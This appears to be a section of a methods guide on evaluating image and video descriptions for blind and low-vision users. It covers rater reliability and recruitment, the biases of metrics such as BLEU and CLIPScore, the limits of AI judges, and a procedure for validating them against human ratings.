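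Showing each rater some descriptions twice, a few days apart, helps separate slips from differences of opinion. Suppose two raters each give their settled opinion on a yes-or-no question 95% of the time and slip otherwise. Each will then repeat their own verdict in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases, and the two would agree with each other equally often if they always held the same opinion. If they agree only 70% of the time, they must hold different opinions on about a quarter of the descriptions, and training them to be more attentive won't resolve those differences.

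An unclear rule is the easiest problem to fix if it is found early. In their test of guessing blind people's questions, Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles had three researchers independently judge the same 30 of the 92 test cases and explain each choice, so that they could agree on a consistent standard. Two of them then judged the other 62. Kim and colleagues invited annotators to ask about awkward cases and sent one answer to everybody when several had the same question. A similar pilot for respect should include phrases that the written rule doesn't clearly cover. If half the raters fail "wheelchair-bound" and the others pass it because the rule mentions only "confined to", the rule needs another example.

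To catch careless raters, Kreiss and colleagues asked a reading-comprehension question at the start and included two descriptions written to be obviously good or bad in a particular way. They also excluded eight sighted participants who took less than 19 minutes. A minimum time like that doesn't work for blind raters, who may listen very fast or take much longer because the form slows them down. Most BLV participants in the same study took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, though they had more questions to answer.

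When nobody has a list of right answers, statistical models can estimate them together with the raters' reliability. Do and colleagues trace their method partly to this work. In a model by Whitehill and colleagues from 2009, the chance that rater *i* labels item *j* correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i \beta_j}}$$

where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. On an item with β = 1, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time, and one with an ability of 0 is only guessing. An ability of −1 means being right 27% of the time, which is worse than chance. A later model by Bachrach and colleagues similarly estimates ability, difficulty and the correct answers together.

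Such models work well for questions like whether a photograph contains a dog. They can do harm on a value criterion, because they assume that there is one right answer and tend to choose the majority's. In the last section's example, only the rater who uses a wheelchair objected to "bravely gives a talk". If the same four people split that way on every similar phrase, the model may well give the objector a negative ability and reverse that person's votes, so that each objection counts as evidence that the phrase is fine.

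Models that allow for more than one kind of rater are safer. In 2010, Welinder and colleagues described raters along several dimensions, which can reveal groups with different standards. The *u* in the Wikipedia study's formula allows only for generosity, so it corrects for a rater who scores everything low but not for one who cares more about relevance than others do. With enough ratings per person, an evaluator can also let the coefficients vary between raters.

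With few raters, it is simpler to report each one separately. Psychias and Gao, who had four, compared their automatic metric with each rater's choices and required a good metric to beat chance for all four. A metric that agreed with three raters but consistently disagreed with the fourth would fail this test, although it could agree well with the average.

Evaluators can report a disagreement among raters in one sentence, such as "one of four raters objected to 'bravely', saying that giving a talk takes no special courage for a wheelchair user". Readers can then decide whether the reason is convincing.

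### Recruitment, numbers and pay

The panels in this research are small.

| Study | BLV raters | Other raters | Ratings per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreiss and colleagues | 16 | 59 sighted | 4 from BLV raters |
| Kim and colleagues | 8 over two rounds | 25 sighted | 2 or 3 from sighted raters |
| Psychias and Gao | 4 | None | 4 per pair of texts |
| Do and colleagues | None | 25 people, plus 3 experts for the reference | 28, plus 19 from AI models |
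| *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* | None recruited as such | 11 subject experts | 5 or 6 |

Having a few people rate many texts doesn't make up for having few people. Suppose raters' real preferences between two systems differ, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each single comparison adds random noise of 1 point. With *R* raters making *N* comparisons each, the standard error of the average preference is

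$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{R} + \frac{1^2}{RN}}$$

Four raters making 400 comparisons each give a standard error of 0.25. Sixteen raters making 100 each, the same total, give about half that, 0.13. Sixteen raters making just 17 each still give 0.14. The 1,600 judgments that Psychias and Gao collected therefore give a precise estimate for their four raters, but a much less precise one for BLV people in general.

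Numbers matter even more for respectful wording, where the most important objection may come from a minority. If a share *p* of a group would object to a phrase, the chance that at least one of *n* raters from that group objects is $1 - (1-p)^n$:

| Raters | If 10% would object | If 20% would object |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 49% |
| 8 | 57% | 83% |
| 16 | 81% | 97% |

Three raters, a common number, would miss a phrase that offends a fifth of the group about half the time.

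That calculation assumes that the raters belong to the group. In the study of disability images, the researchers recruited three raters from the general pool of the recruitment site Prolific without screening for disability. That is defensible for judging a picture's mood, but wouldn't be for judging whether it demeans disabled people. Members of a group can also disagree, as Bennett and colleagues' participants did about how to describe people like themselves. An evaluator therefore needs several raters from each group and shouldn't treat any one of them as speaking for the whole group.

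Evaluators should let raters describe their own identity but not require it. Raters who will read insults about their own group should know this beforehand and be able to skip items without losing pay. If only one rater is transgender, publishing results by group reveals that person's answers, so the evaluator and that rater should first agree on what to publish.

Finding BLV raters takes longer than finding sighted ones. Kreiss and colleagues note that crowdwork platforms are inaccessible to blind workers. They recruited through email lists for BLV people, as did Chen, Iyer and Pavel. These lists tend to reach people who are comfortable with technology. Fifteen of the 16 BLV raters in the Wikipedia study used a screen reader almost always when browsing, and only one described themselves as having low vision, although most people with impaired vision have some useful sight. None of Kim and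 colleagues' eight participants listed a guide dog among their main navigation aids, and a guide-dog user may need different directions from someone with a cane.

Open recruitment brings other problems. The researchers who needed subject experts advertised on social media and had to remove fraudulent responses, leaving 28 usable ones. They recruited 20 people, of whom 11 finished.

BLV raters in the Wikipedia study received $75, or $30 to $50 an hour, while sighted raters received $6.15, or about $12 to $18 an hour. Kim and colleagues paid both BLV participants and the annotators who filtered requests about $34 for a session of up to two hours. The higher rate for BLV raters in the Wikipedia study seems fair, since they are in demand and may have to struggle with an awkward form. That study's BLV panel cost $1,200. At the same rate, collecting four BLV ratings per image for three systems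 on 100 images would take 71 sessions and cost about $5,300.

Do and colleagues deliberately left BLV users out of their main group of raters, arguing that accessibility research already asks a great deal of them and that it would be wrong to take up their time with a framework not yet tested for basic consistency. But once a framework is stable, its criteria are hard to change, and blind users may be asked to rate the wrong things. The researchers reduced this risk by involving two blind professionals from the start. One, who checks audio descriptions for a living, noticed delivery problems, such as narration over essential dialogue, that made accurate descriptions unusable.

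## Replacing raters with metrics and AI judges

A team that changes its captioning system every week can't recruit a new panel of blind and low-vision raters each time, so it scores most versions with software. Before relying on those scores for usefulness or respectful wording, the team should show that they agree with the scores of people in a position to judge the criterion, and that they fall when someone makes a description worse. It should check both because software can meet one condition and fail the other.

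### Habits inherited from reference texts

A reference-based metric gives higher scores to descriptions that resemble the references, so it also rewards the reference writers' wording habits. Suppose a crowdworker described the photograph of the speaker as "A man confined to a wheelchair gives a talk". The table gives the BLEU scores of four other descriptions against that reference, calculated on single words with the usual penalty for texts shorter than the reference.

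| Description | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "A person confined to a wheelchair gives a talk" | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| "A person who uses a wheelchair gives a talk" | 6 of 9 | 0.67 |
| "A person gives a talk" | 4 of 5 | 0.36 |
| "A person who uses a wheelchair gives a talk on a stage in front of a large screen" | 6 of 18 | 0.33 |

The metric ranks the demeaning description first because it repeats the crowdworker's phrase. It ranks the longest description last because every extra word lowers the score, although a blind reader might want to know about the stage and the screen. Adding more references helps only if their writers have different writing habits.

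In *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences*, Kapur and Kreiss (2024) reused the Wikipedia ratings, in which sighted and blind or low-vision (BLV) people had scored the same descriptions. They scored 68 of these descriptions with BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, using the other descriptions of the same image for the same article as references. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and different forms of a word, while ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Scores on all three metrics correlated more strongly with the sighted ratings than with the BLV ratings.

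Kapur and Kreiss then used every description of an image as a reference, regardless of which article it was for, which gave 250 examples. Correlations with the BLV ratings mostly fell, as one would expect if BLV readers care about context. METEOR and ROUGE-L became worse predictors of both groups' ratings, but BLEU on single words and word pairs became a better one. No metric's scores correlated significantly with description length, although the BLV raters had preferred longer descriptions.

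Some of the gap between the two groups may be noise. Each description had four BLV ratings and probably more sighted ones, and averages of fewer ratings tend to be less reliable, which lowers their correlation with any metric. If a metric's true correlation were 0.40 with both groups, but the reliability of the averages were 0.7 for the sighted raters and 0.5 for the BLV raters, the measured correlations would be about 0.33 and 0.28. With 68 examples, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with true values from about 0.07 to 0.50. The metrics all show a gap in the same direction, but they are not fully independent evidence because they count much the same overlaps in the same texts.

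Kapur and Kreiss's study is a good reason not to assume these metrics are neutral, but it can't show how large the bias is. All the images came from Wikipedia, and few descriptions had as many as eight references. Kapur and Kreiss also list needs they didn't test, including signs of uncertainty and language that respects people's identity.

### Metrics that use the image

Referenceless metrics don't need crowdworkers to write reference descriptions, but most of them, including CLIPScore, don't account for the page an image appears on. Kreiss and colleagues pointed out in their Wikipedia study that reference-based metrics can account for the page if the people who wrote the references saw it.

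Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) built *ContextRef*, a test of referenceless metrics that includes the page where each image appears. They took 204 alt texts by Wikipedia editors, with the surrounding articles, and collected about four ratings of each alt text from sighted people. They also made the examples worse in ten ways, such as adding an irrelevant sentence to the description or swapping the article for another. A good metric should give a lower score after each of these changes.

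Most of the metrics had a correlation of about 0.4 with the ratings, but none passed all ten tests. The table covers two of the metrics. The CLIP metric is a version of CLIPScore that also takes the article into account. Frozen is a language model that receives the picture as a word and scores a description by how predictable it is. The researchers also trained both metrics on the ratings and the damaged examples together, then tested them on examples held back from training.

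| Damage | CLIP: score fell | CLIP after training | Frozen: score fell | Frozen after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description belongs to another image | 100% | 100% | 67% | 69% |
| Names and dates replaced | 76% | 81% | 86% | 86% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 80% | 100% | 2% | 20% |
| Whole description repeated | 66% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Article swapped | 44% | 49% | 59% | 66% |

Frozen never lowered the score of a repeated description, because repetition makes text more predictable, but someone using a screen reader would have to hear it twice. Further training fixed most of CLIP's faults, but its scores still did not reflect the article, and their correlation with the ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.30. These models date from 2023. Current vision-language models can process a whole article along with the image, but they need the same test because they may not use the article when judging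 a description.

Referenceless metrics also have biases that come from the data used to train the underlying model. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, collected 92,049 images of men and women in 88 professions, doing 52 activities or with 39 kinds of object. For each image they wrote a caption with the right gender and one with the wrong gender, such as "a woman who is a dentist" and "a man who is a dentist". They counted a concept as biased if a metric picked the right caption significantly more often for one gender than for the other. CLIPScore was biased on 55% of the concepts. For example, it picked the right caption more often for women with "necklace" and for men with "miner".

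The word-overlap metrics had no bias on this test, but only because every reference contained the right gender. If the reference is "a photo of a woman who is a doctor", then "a person who is a doctor" matches as many words as "a man who is a doctor". BLEU would therefore penalize a describer who leaves gender out as heavily as one who gets it wrong. The test also relies on the assumption that annotators can tell someone's gender from a photograph, a limitation that Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

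The errors can spread to the captioning system. Qiu and colleagues found that the captioning model FIBER got the gender wrong on 6.3% of their images. When they corrected its captions with a simple rule, the average CLIPScore stayed at 66.2, so the metric did not reflect the correction. When they trained FIBER to earn a higher CLIPScore, its gender errors rose to 6.8%. On COCO images, they rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, whereas training on CIDEr reduced them to 1.2%. These changes are small, but the training was brief (one pass through the first set of images and three through COCO).

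### Judges built for blind readers

Some newer judges have criteria designed for BLV users. Kim and colleagues built VL-Guide-S, the automatic evaluator of walking directions, in two stages. In stage 1 they added a small output layer to a vision-language model and trained it to predict a single human score for an image and its text, using general collections of rated captions and generated images before their own data. In stage 2 they froze the model. For each example *i* they took the list of numbers $z_i$ that the model produces internally, and fitted a simple formula to predict the seven separate scores $y_i$, such as safety and sufficiency:

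$$\min_{W,b} \sum_i \lVert y_i - (W z_i + b) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The last term discourages large weights to keep the formula from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The design lets VL-Guide-S score some 14,000 captions in about two hours, 97.8% less time than the 90 hours an existing judge took. Its weakness is that each of the seven scores depends on features the model learned while predicting overall quality. If general raters never cared about something, such as whether a direction would frighten a blind walker, the model may not have learned to represent it.

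VL-Guide-S predicts sighted people's ratings of ordinary captions well, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of up to 0.59. A tau of 0.59 means that the judge and the raters order about 80% of pairs the same way, while a tau of 0 means 50%. The two main test sets of walking directions, however, contain sighted annotators' judgments. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues compared lighter metrics with the ratings from their BLV participants:

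| Metric | Tau with expert ratings of ordinary captions | Tau with BLV ratings of walking directions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| PAC-S, a relative of CLIPScore | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| BLIP-S, based on another image–text model | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| BLIP-S after training on BLV-style directions | 0.52 | 0.10 |

Training on 11,200 examples raised the last figure by 0.002. A tau of 0.10 puts about 55% of pairs in the right order, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Part of the problem is that the ratings came from eight people and clustered around 4 out of 5, which left little variation for a metric to predict. The gap is still too wide to treat a good result on ordinary captions as evidence about blind users.

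*Towards Blind and Low-Vision Accessibility of Lightweight VLMs and Custom LLM-Evals* (Baghel, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) presents two sets of criteria for video descriptions from models small enough to run on a phone. One set covers spatial orientation, social interaction, actions and events, and ambience. The other, for getting around, covers descriptiveness, objectivity, accuracy and clarity. A language model scores each criterion from 1 to 10. The two models tested did worst on actions and events, averaging between 1.9 and 2.7.

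The criteria are sensible, and a developer could learn more from them than from a BLEU score. But the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, handles only text. It compares each description with a reference that another model, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, wrote from three or four frames of the video. Baghel and colleagues cite Kapur and Kreiss on the bias of reference-based metrics, yet their own references reflect a model's habits instead of those of sighted crowdworkers. If somebody leaves a bag in the hallway between two frames, a description that mentions it could lose marks for accuracy.

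Baghel and colleagues report no ratings by BLV people, so nobody can tell whether the new scores follow their preferences better than BLEU does. (The scores also need careful reading. The paper describes the smaller model as consistently more objective, but its own table has the larger one ahead on indoor videos, 5.19 to 5.02.)

Venugopalan and colleagues compared their automatic scores for audio description with people's scores. Eight sighted raters scored 42 videos, and seven BLV people scored four videos each, for 28 evaluations. Simple calculations agreed well with the sighted raters' scores. The number of seconds in which narration overlapped speech had a rank correlation of −0.47 with ratings of the sound, which is negative as expected because more overlap is worse.

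The researchers used an AI judge to assess writing quality, either by comparing the narration with a professional's script or by working from the video and a transcript of the speech. The table gives the rank correlations with the BLV ratings.

| Quality | Judge compares with the script | Judge uses the video |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Clear | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Objective | 0.34 | 0.37 |
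| Accurate | −0.26 | 0.24 |

Venugopalan and colleagues conclude that dropping the script fixed the accuracy score, because a judge with a script penalizes true details that the professional left out. That is plausible, but neither accuracy figure is statistically significant. With 28 evaluations, the true values could lie between about −0.58 and 0.12 for the judge with the script and between −0.14 and 0.57 for the judge with the video. BLV listeners are also the wrong people to test an accuracy score against. Sighted raters scored accuracy in the same study, but the published comparisons don't include their ratings. The result for descriptiveness is firmer and more relevant, since listeners can judge how much a narration lets them picture.

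Overlap between the narration and speech in the video barely correlated with the BLV ratings of sound (0.13) because the study's video player cut off the narration whenever somebody in the video spoke. Listeners therefore heard unfinished sentences instead of overlapping speech.

In their study of lecture descriptions, Psychias and Gao found that AI judges agreed with individual blind and low-vision (BLV) raters on 54–77% of choices between two descriptions. Agreement varied more widely on separate criteria. The automatic rubric agreed with raters on 89.1% of clear-cut cases about pointing words such as "this" and "here", which mean little to someone who can't see what the speaker is pointing at. On length, it agreed with them on only 16.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it favored brevity, a professional preference that the raters didn't share.

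### Why respectful wording is the hardest to automate

Disrespectful phrases are rare, which makes even a good judge hard to use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 descriptions contain one, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless descriptions. It flags 9 real faults and about 50 false alarms, which suggests a fault rate of 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. A judge that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy is useless as a measure here. If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the total can be corrected:

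$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

In the example, that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01. The correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If that rate is really 6% but the evaluator believes it is 5%, the corrected fault rate comes out at 2.2%, more than double the true 1%. The correction also doesn't show which of the flagged descriptions are really faulty, so somebody has to read all 59, which is still far less work than reading 1,000.

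Rarity also spoils the data that researchers use to check judges, as it did with THumB's totals.

Inclusive-language rules depend on information outside the description, such as whether a biography confirms that the person shown is "a blind Black woman". A list of banned words can't check that. An AI judge needs the same notes that human raters get, and *ContextRef*'s tests with swapped articles suggest that it may ignore them.

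A judge that isn't given the image, like the one in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, can find "confined to a wheelchair" but can't detect that the description leaves out a wheelchair or mentions one that isn't there. Even with the image, a judge may make the same mistake as the system it is judging. If both mistake a woman with short hair for a man, the judge will accept the word "man" in the description.

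An AI judge's agreement with a general pool of raters is also weak evidence of its quality. If only the wheelchair user among four raters objects to "bravely gives a talk", a judge that passes the phrase matches the majority label and seems to outperform the person best placed to know. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooled labels often make AI judges seem to match or surpass people when the raters disagree. In one set of 23 items with low consensus, the people agreed with each other hardly more than chance (0.03, where 0 is chance), but one judge's agreement with the pooled label was 0.53.

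### A validation procedure

The evaluator should validate the judge separately on each criterion and for a stated use. A judge used to choose between two systems only has to rank them correctly, but one used to screen descriptions before publication has to miss very few faults. Using the judge's score as a training reward requires the strongest evidence, because training will reinforce any fault the judge misses, as it did with CLIPScore and gender. The evaluator should write down the acceptable error rates before running the judge.

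The test set should contain descriptions that nobody used while writing the judge's prompt, in three groups:

- ordinary descriptions from the systems under test, in their natural proportions
- altered copies with known faults (the demeaning phrases, omissions and refusals suggested earlier, plus wrong doses, swapped pages and repeated sentences)
- acceptable descriptions that look like faults, such as "a blind Black woman" with a biography that confirms it

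The altered copies make up for the rarity of real faults, and the acceptable ones show whether a judge is simply reacting to words like "blind". If a judge catches all *n* planted faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), or about 10% for 30 faults and 1% for 300.

People who can judge each criterion then score the test set, and the evaluator keeps every rater's answers. The raters should receive the descriptions as users would, through a screen reader or the real player, to avoid problems like the cut-off narration.

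The judge's agreement with these raters means little without a human figure to compare it with. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and an AI judge scored images, messages and acronyms that participants had made with chatbots. The paper treats agreement among people as the practical ceiling for the judge. On images, though, the judge's correlation with the people's average was 0.575, while pairs of people correlated at only 0.387. The comparison is unfair to the people, because an average of three is steadier than any one of them. If pairs of raters correlate at *r*, a fourth person of the same reliability should correlate with the average of the three at about

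$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+2r)/3}}$$

For images this gives 0.50, so the judge did slightly better than a fourth person would have. For messages it gives 0.39, but the judge scored 0.17. With more raters, the evaluator can measure the baseline directly by comparing each person with the average of the others.

The evaluator should also rerun the judge with a reworded prompt and with a different model. Kim and colleagues found that one scoring model's tau with the same expert ratings ranged from 0.17 to 0.26 across three prompts. Venugopalan and colleagues found that judges from different companies differed in leniency, though their scores correlated at 0.38 to 0.74. They recommend using one judge for all the systems in a comparison. Do and colleagues warn that a single agreement figure does not show prompt sensitivity or differences in difficulty.

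These are the numbers to publish for each criterion:

| Number | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Correlation with BLV ratings and with sighted ratings, separately, with 95% intervals | The sighted figure is clearly higher |
| Correlation of one BLV rater with the average of the others | The judge falls well short of it |
| Agreement on items where raters mostly agreed and where they split | The judge seems to beat people only where they split |
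| Share of altered copies that score lower, for each kind of damage | Swapping the page makes no difference |
| Catch rate and false-alarm rate for wording faults, by type of fault and group described, with the number of faults tested | A good average hides a group whose insults get through |
| Correlation between score and length, for the judge and for BLV raters | The two have opposite signs |
| Average score of a refusal | It beats a usable description with a small fault |
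| Change in scores and ranking with another prompt or judge | The best system changes |

Confidence intervals for correlations narrow slowly as the sample grows. A correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.63 when measured on 100 descriptions, and 0.42 to 0.57 on 400. The real uncertainty is larger when the same few people rate the same texts.

A judge that passes the test still needs supervision. People from the groups described should read everything it flags for disrespect, together with a random sample of what it doesn't flag. If they find nothing disrespectful in a sample of 300, the rate of disrespectful descriptions among the rest of the unflagged ones is probably below 1%. The evaluator should repeat the whole test when the judge's developer updates the model, when the rules on wording change, or when the captioning system's writing style changes. A judge tested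 only on one-sentence captions may handle a paragraph about someone's appearance quite differently.
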